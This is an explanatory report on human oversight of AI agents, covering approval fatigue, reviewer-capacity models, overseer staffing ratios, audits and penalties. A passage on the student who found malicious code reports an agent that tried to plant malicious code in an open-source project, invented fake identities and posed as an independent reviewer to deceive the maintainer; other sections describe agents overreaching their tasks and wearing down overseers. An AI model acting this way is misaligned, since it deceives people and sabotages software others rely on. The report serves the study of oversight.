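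People check a machine less when it is usually right, as in Uber's test cars. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people who had a reliable but imperfect computer aid in a simulated flying task missed more of the problems it failed to point out than people without the aid did. A year later, Skitka and her colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem the aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice. The second person added little because both crew members could rely on the same aid.

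In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her "irony of automation", a more capable system leaves its operators with less skill and less awareness of what is going on, but they must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. Adding staff could make this worse, because each person would have fewer cases to practise on.

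### How often people approve what agents ask

Anthropic has published the most data on how people respond to agents' requests. Claude Code traditionally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

A careful person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they clearly can say no. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous.

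Users also let agents run without any approvals more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, the share exceeded 40% by a user's 750th session. Some of this trust may be justified, since experienced users know which tasks the agent does well. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

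*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine without showing what the script will do to the user's files, and a second reviewer who saw the same prompt would know no more than the first.

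Anthropic also tested how carefully people read the prompts. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers knew they were taking part in a test, and they approved most of the dangerous commands even early on, when they should have been fresh.

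### Information, time and skill

Reviewers do much better with better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the problem is in how the agent made the file.

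Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt, and 32.5% when they saw the user's instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. They approved 24.2% when the display also linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect, but chance could explain the difference between these last two results.

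The linked display slowed decisions from a median of 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 seconds. People also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

A company could spend the same 33 seconds on two reviewers with ordinary prompts and let either of them block the action. If each approves 55% of forbidden requests and their mistakes are independent, both will approve 30% of them. That is worse than one reviewer with the linked display, and the real figure would probably be higher, because both reviewers would lack the same information. So it seems better to improve the prompt before adding a reviewer.

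However, better prompts may require more staff. At 16 seconds per decision, one person can judge about 220 requests an hour, but at 33 seconds only about 108. A company that improved its prompts without hiring more reviewers or reducing the number of requests would put its reviewers under pressure to skip the new information. The experiment also made the task easier in one respect, because half the requests were forbidden, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert.

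A clearer display can also make reviewers overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface for checking an agent's work raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

Managers can't rely on overseers to say when they need a second opinion, because overseers are often confident even when they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code sometimes contained a defect that passed the visible tests. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

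Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer reviews alone would help. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that met a staffing minimum by hiring beginners might therefore catch far fewer errors than one that hired the same number of advanced programmers.

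The experiment also shows that people's alertness can fade soon after a warning. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit Wolfe's finding that people search less well when they rarely find anything.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't always improve oversight. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or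 deleting things. They received an average of 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only 40% of the overreach.

People in this second group approved most of the actions that got through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, and some may have welcomed an extra, such as the $12 travel insurance. Yan assigned part of this group without randomisation, and 18 prompts in a few minutes is too light a load to show how rest affects tired reviewers.

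### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, models what happens when one reviewer gets too many requests. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The model treats the 83 actions in the last two groups as dangerous.

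As in Wang and Rachev's model, software scores each action for risk and escalates those above a threshold. They go to one reviewer, whose reliability follows a simple rule:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews − capacity)

A reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, is 1 until the reviewer reaches capacity, and it never falls below 0.2. With a capacity of 25 reviews, reliability falls to 0.5 by the 50th review and to 0.2 by the 65th, where it stays.

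Dangerous actions can get through because the software never escalates them or because the reviewer is too tired to notice them. With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions gives the best result, but 42% of the dangerous ones still get through. If the software escalates everything, 57% get through. Doubling the capacity to 50 reduces the 42% to 22% and the 57% to 39%.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The finding that too much escalation makes the system less safe follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The percentages also depend on a small set of difficult actions, so they aren't estimates of how often real reviewers fail.

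The model has only one reviewer, but its formula can be used to estimate how much others might help. If the software escalates all 125 actions and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the queue, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 misses about 52% of the dangerous actions. (Turan's 57% depends on the actual order of the actions.) The table extends this to more reviewers, assuming that either of two reviewers can block an action and that their mistakes are independent.

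| Arrangement | Reviews per person | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 125 | 52% |
| Two reviewers who both check everything | 125 | 38% |
| Two reviewers who split the queue | 62 or 63 | 23% |
| Five reviewers who split the queue | 25 | none |

Under these assumptions, two people catch more errors when they divide the work than when both must sign every approval, because double signing tires them both. A rule that required two signatures without requiring more staff would do even worse, since it would double everyone's workload.

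The result in the last row is unrealistically good because the model leaves out mistakes by fresh reviewers. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If overseers performed like them, a company with enough staff to keep everyone fresh would still miss about five dangerous commands in six.

### Agents that weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues blame much of the problem on how companies design agents, which produce more than anyone can read and interrupt people for approval on the software's schedule. People cope by taking shortcuts. Developers may treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes the tests, as many of Dissanayake's participants seem to have done.

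*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, describes a possible feedback loop. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. Tired overseers tend to approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training can favour agents that produce more of it, which makes careful review even harder. The paper doesn't measure this loop in a working system.

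Its broader claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. Dissanayake's experiment is slight evidence against the claim, because people who often delegated work to AI were no worse at resolving defects. But a single session with 36 people can't show how skills change over several years.

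Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds, several of which need little or no extra staff. "Strategic friction" makes people think before they approve, for example by having them record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. "Decision design" saves reviewers' attention for cases that need it. For example, an agent might finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together, after software has checked whatever doesn't require judgement. "Role design" assigns review to people who have the right expertise and don't benefit from the approval, and removes targets that reward speed.

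"Behavioural monitoring" looks for signs that overseers have stopped paying attention, such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

Training and scheduling are the remedies that most clearly need more people. Overseers would regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. If each of the 14 overseers on duty in the earlier example spent one hour of an eight-hour shift away from the queue for these purposes, the company would need 16 on duty to provide the same cover. A ratio of overseers to agents wouldn't ensure that they got this time away, because the company could meet the ratio with 16 people who never left the queue.

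### When a second check adds something

A second reviewer, like a second monitor, adds most when the two make different mistakes, but there are some errors that nearly everyone misses. In Dissanayake's experiment, the share of participants who resolved the hidden defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Suppose a company's agents produce these two kinds of defect equally often. One reviewer would catch about 42% of them. Two would catch 66% if their mistakes were unrelated, but they would catch only 55% because both tend to miss the harder kind. A third reviewer would add about six percentage points. Nearly all the defects that remained would be the harder kind, which call for a specialist or a different test.

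Some evidence from medicine favours double-checking. In a simulation that Douglass and colleagues reported in 2018, nurses prepared medicines with either a single or a double check. Of the double-checking teams, 33% noticed a wrong dose and 100% noticed a wrong vial, compared with 9% and 54% of the single-checking teams. The trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Double-checking may have worked better here than in Skitka's two-person crews because the nurses had specific items to verify, while the crews could rely on a computer to notice problems.

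Human reviewers can also raise different concerns from one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that comments from two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same point in 3.4% of comparisons, compared with 20.9% for two AI reviewers. This suggests that people can add variety to automated checks. But two overseers probably overlap more than two scientists do, because a scientific paper has many things to criticise, whereas an overseer usually has to answer one question about an agent's action.

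Adding a different kind of check helps little if it is done carelessly. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those 116. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that added such a reviewer could truthfully advertise human oversight of every command while gaining almost no protection.

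### The student who found the malicious code

People do stop some harmful actions. Anthropic built one of its test sets from 52 actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted, and some of those actions came from sessions where the employee had refused permission.

A better-known case came from the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent in a cybersecurity test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access and disabled some of its safeguards. The agent created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

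Reuters (2026) reports that a stranger helped the maintainer. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to add to his CV, spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to support this claim. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that the agent claimed, through this account, to have reviewed the code independently.

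To anyone reading the discussion, two people now vouched for the code and one opposed it. A rule that counted approvals would have favoured the agent. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

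Demir succeeded because he had the skill to understand the code, time to investigate and a safe way to test it. He also had no stake in accepting it. An overseer with two minutes per case and a target to meet might have deferred to the apparent majority. Most people may be easier to fool than Demir. In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), fewer than one in ten of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

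A few successes can't show how often human review works, because attacks that nobody notices go unreported. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

### How to tell whether more staff would help

A company can test whether more reviewers would help before it hires any. It could give some of its overseers half their usual number of cases for a few weeks, without changing anything else, and compare how many planted cases they and their colleagues catch. If the overseers with fewer cases catch clearly more, they were short of time, and more staff should make the agents safer. The new staff would need the authority to refuse an action and enough time to run tests or trace what the agent did.

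If the two groups catch about the same, the company should look at which cases they miss. Cases that everyone misses point to poor information or a lack of expertise, and another person with the same screen and training is unlikely to help. If different people miss different cases, a second review is worth paying for, at least for actions that are hard to undo. The reviewers should decide without seeing each other's answers, and the company should employ enough of them that the extra reviews don't use up the time it was trying to protect.

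## Could a minimum be enforced on software agents?

AI agents are much harder for an inspector to count than the nurses and patients on a hospital ward, because an agent can start a dozen others, finish its task in seconds, or share one running program with many others. Before a government could enforce a minimum of one overseer for every 20 agents, it would have to define what counts as one agent, and operators could save a lot of money by exploiting the definition.

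### What to count

The obvious unit for a minimum is the number of agents running at once, but a company can lower that number by restructuring its software. At one overseer per 20 agents, a bank with 1,000 customer-service agents would need 50 overseers on duty. (The fleets in this part are invented.) If its engineers rewrite the software so that each program handles ten conversations, the bank can report 100 agents and keep only five overseers, although its customers face the same risks as before. Sub-agents, which are started by other agents, are easier to track. In the control system that Besanson proposes, the record of each action identifies the chain of people and agents behind it, so an inspector could find every sub-agent.

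Counting agent-hours, where one agent running for an hour counts as one, would include short-lived agents that a spot check might miss. But a daily total can hide bursts of activity. A laboratory that ran 50,000 agents for two minutes once a day would use about 1,670 agent-hours, about as many as 70 agents running all day, so four overseers would satisfy a 1:20 rule. Faster computers would also lower the count, because agents would take the same actions in less time.

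Actions, such as searches, payments and changes to files, are closer to what causes harm. But if an agent writes and runs a script that sends 500 payments, a log might record that as one action. A rule that counted every action would also give a harmless search the same weight as a payment.

Counting only high-risk actions avoids that problem but gives operators a reason to keep actions just below the high-risk threshold. In one of Besanson's examples, a person must approve any purchase order of €50,000 or more. An agent could split a €90,000 order into two of €45,000, and neither would need approval. The regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to add up all orders to the same supplier over a week.

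The number of escalations is the best guide to how much work overseers have, but it is a poor basis for a legal minimum because the company decides what its agents escalate. A company could halve its required staff by raising the threshold for escalation. The agents that most need supervision may also escalate least often.

High-risk actions are probably the best of these units, as long as the regulator defines them and they leave a record outside the agents' own software. For example, a bank's ledger records every payment, no matter how many agents the bank claims to have.

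### Three fleets under three rules

A 1:20 ratio can be compared with a default stop and with a standard that requires people to answer 95% of escalations within five minutes.

Suppose a developer has 30 coding agents, each asking one question an hour that takes a minute to answer. The bank's agents send 120 escalations an hour, each taking five minutes, as in the earlier queueing example. The laboratory has 50,000 research agents running at any moment. Each runs for two minutes, so 1.5 million start every hour. If one in 100,000 needs help, people receive 15 cases an hour, each taking ten minutes.

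| Fleet | People on duty at 1:20 | People needed to answer 95% within five minutes | People needed with a default stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, 30 coding agents | 2 | 1 | None while the agents wait |
| Bank, 1,000 customer-service agents | 50 | 13 | None to block payments, 11 to keep up with the queue |
| Laboratory, 50,000 research agents | 2,500 | 5 | None while the agents wait |

The ratio is too strict for most developers. Someone who works alone would have to hire a second person or run no more than 20 agents, even to build a game. A default stop suits this work better, since a coding agent that waits over lunch does no harm. But developers can often switch off approval prompts, so the law would have to specify which actions must always wait for approval, such as deleting a customer's database.

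At the bank, 50 overseers would share ten hours of work every hour, so each would be busy only 20% of the time, which is probably too little to keep them alert. But if a wave of fraud multiplied escalations by six, they would fall behind. Thirteen people could meet the response-time standard on an ordinary day, but they could also meet it by approving every escalation without reading it.

A default stop protects the bank's customers from wrong payments, but some delays can still harm them. When a customer reports a stolen card, an agent that does nothing leaves the thief free to spend. Freezing the card is the safer default, though it could leave a customer who has only mislaid the card unable to pay for petrol. The bank still needs people who can sort out such cases quickly.

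The ratio is unreasonable for the laboratory. Covering 2,500 posts around the clock would take more than 12,000 employees, who would spend most of their time watching agents read papers. The response-time standard requires only five people on duty, but that figure depends on how often agents ask for help. If one in 1,000 asked, the laboratory would need more than 250 people, so it would have a strong incentive to make its agents ask less often.

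A default stop also misses harm that builds up from many small actions. If each of the 50,000 agents requested one page a minute from the same small website, the site would receive more than 800 requests a second and might well crash. No single request would look dangerous enough to stop. The laboratory would need to limit the fleet's total traffic, even if it added more overseers.

### Complying on paper

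An operator can also exaggerate its number of overseers. The bank could list 50 branch employees who have the monitoring screen open while they serve customers. Social media companies' figures already have a similar ambiguity. Social Media Today reported that X told the EU it had 1,849 moderators but noted that they "are not specifically designated to only work on EU matters". An inspector could avoid this problem by counting the hours people spend on escalations, which the software can log, instead of the names on a list.

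Outsourcing makes the list harder to check. If five banks hire the same contractor, each could list the same 50 people, who would be counted as 250. Contractors can do the work well, but a regulator would need access to the contractor's roster, with an ID number for each worker that stays the same across clients.

Some overseers may have no real power to stop an agent. An inspector could test this by visiting at three in the morning, choosing someone on duty and asking them to halt a test agent. If the overseer has to call a manager first, the manager has the authority, and the bank should count only the manager toward the minimum. The inspector should also check how often managers reverse overseers' refusals, since people soon stop refusing if their refusals never make a difference.

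An inspector needs to know when thresholds changed to detect whether they were raised. Besanson recommends that each threshold have a named owner, a record of who approved it and a history of changes. If the bank raised its threshold the same week it cut its overseers, the inspector could run the previous month's cases through the new setting and look at those that would no longer reach a person.

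### Small, hidden and foreign operators

Lawmakers often exempt small companies from paperwork. The EU spares micro and small companies from its reports on content moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Such exemptions make sense when a company's number of employees roughly reflects how much harm it can do, but three people can run 50,000 agents. An exemption for agents should therefore depend on what the agents are allowed to do, for example how much money they can move in a day.

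A company that rents its AI model is billed for use by the supplier, which keeps records. An inspector could compare the bills with the company's own logs and ask about any large gap. A company that runs an open model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers has no such bills. Its payments and emails still leave records with banks and email providers, but work that stays inside the company may leave none. Strict rules that covered only rented models would also push some operators towards open ones.

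A staffing minimum would not affect criminals who run agents anonymously, because they wouldn't report their staffing. It could cover foreign suppliers if the law made the local customer responsible. A French bank that rented 1,000 agents from a company abroad would then have to prove that enough people oversaw them, wherever those people worked.

Acting directly against a foreign company can cause a diplomatic dispute. The EU fined X €120 million for breaking its transparency rules, and the US government has announced it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

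### What published staffing figures have revealed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best existing test of whether disclosure can keep companies honest about oversight staffing. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish reports at least every six months. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the reports to give the number of people who moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications, training and support, but it sets no minimum number of moderators.

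The breakdown by language showed gaps that a total would have hidden. Kroet reported that TikTok had more than 6,000 EU moderators in early 2024 but only six for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that millions of EU users of smaller platforms, including X, post in languages that no moderator covers. The Media Leader reported that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although its users wrote 78 times as many posts in Italian. A similar breakdown for agents might show that a bank had plenty of overseers for refunds but none who understood mortgages.

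The reports have also led the European Commission to ask further questions. X's report of March 2024 showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since October and now covered seven EU languages instead of 11. In May the Commission, which was already investigating X, gave the company nine days to supply detailed information and internal documents about its moderation staff, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024). The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A regulator of AI agents could likewise use staffing reports to decide where to look first.

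However, the figures are often unreliable. Standard templates became compulsory in July 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight large platforms' first reports using these templates. X listed slightly more English-speaking moderators than total moderators. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without assigning them to any language or explaining why. Meta's figures for some languages, such as Spanish, included people who work on content from outside the EU.

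Trujillo and colleagues could also check the platforms' reports on moderation decisions, because platforms must file a separate record of each decision in a public database. YouTube reported taking nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its rules (excluding advertisements), but the database contained only about 170,000. The researchers caution that the two systems may count differently and that they can't tell which is closer to the truth. Still, nobody could have found the gap if YouTube had filed only one set of figures. Operators of agents should likewise have to report in at least two ways that an inspector can compare.

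Even accurate staff numbers don't show whether there are enough people. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined 540,000 Twitter posts from one day in September 2022 and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. The study also simulated a system in which software ranks posts by how hateful and popular they seem, and people review the highest-ranked first. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this system would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, on average across six languages.

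The simulation assumed slower reviews than platforms probably use, so real moderators might have done better. But it estimated what a list of employees could achieve, which is more useful to a regulator than a ratio. Outsiders could run it because the posts were public. Agents' logs are mostly private, so an inspector would have to run the equivalent test.

### What an inspector would check

An inspector could choose one hour from the past month, such as 3 to 4 a.m. on a Tuesday, and ask the bank to reconstruct it. The bank would have to show which agents were running, what they were allowed to do, and what thresholds applied. It would also have to provide the roster and a record of every escalation, including when an agent raised it, when a person decided it, and that person's name.

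These records are most useful together. If the ledger shows 400 payments large enough to need approval but the log shows only 350 approvals, 50 payments bypassed the overseers. If six people were on the payroll that night but 13 names appear on the decisions, somebody was probably using colleagues' accounts. The inspector would then check the month's results from planted test cases, because the overseers could all have been present and still caught nothing.

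Software could do some of this work. Besanson built a prototype that checks, for each action in a log, which rules applied, whether the system enforced them and what happened next. Besanson tested it only on simulated purchasing and warns that a system can produce flawless records while following the wrong rules.

The operator could also falsify its logs, as ships' crews have done with their rest records. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that platforms submit a cryptographic hash with each report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An operator of agents could send the regulator a hash of its logs every night. This would stop it from rewriting the logs after an accident, but not from recording false information to begin with. Overseers would often know about false entries, so they need a safe way to report them. The EU already has an anonymous channel for employees of large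 platforms, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

An inspector chosen by the operator has a conflict of interest. The DSA requires large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. X replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, after the firm wrote a relatively critical report, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). X may have had other reasons, but the replacement could still discourage auditors from criticizing clients they want to keep. Zornetta (2026) studied the audits of 19 platforms and found that the disclosures were difficult to verify. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the operator for the audit.

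A staffing rule would be easiest to enforce at banks, which already have supervisors who can demand records and visit offices. Nobody regularly inspects developers who work alone, and starting would waste money. Random checks after complaints would probably be enough, with full audits only for large fleets and for agents that can do serious harm.

### Penalties

Fines deter a company only if it expects to pay them. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate speech would have cost Twitter about 1.3% of its annual revenue. The maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of worldwide revenue. The researchers conclude that moderation is the rational choice. On those figures, however, a company that cared only about money would cut its moderators if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below 13% a year. KPMG, which audits platforms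 under the EU's Digital Services Act, counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations but only one fine.

A cap on the size of the fleet is harder to treat as a business expense, and California can already impose one on robotaxi companies. Suppose an inspector finds that the bank has eight overseers on duty instead of the 13 it needs. Eight people can answer 95% of escalations within five minutes if the bank runs about 600 agents, so the regulator could limit the bank to 600 until it hires more people. The bank would lose business every day it stayed short of staff. Its customers would also wait longer, so the regulator should let the bank keep urgent services, such as freezing stolen cards, at full capacity.

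The bank could evade a cap on agents by merging several into one program. The regulator could instead limit how many payments the bank's payment system accepts from the fleet each hour.

Penalties should be much heavier for false records than for staff shortages. A bank that loses six overseers to flu, pauses some of its agents and tells the regulator the same day has roughly met the rule's purpose. If it faces the same fine as a bank that invents six names for its records, it may falsify its own records next time.
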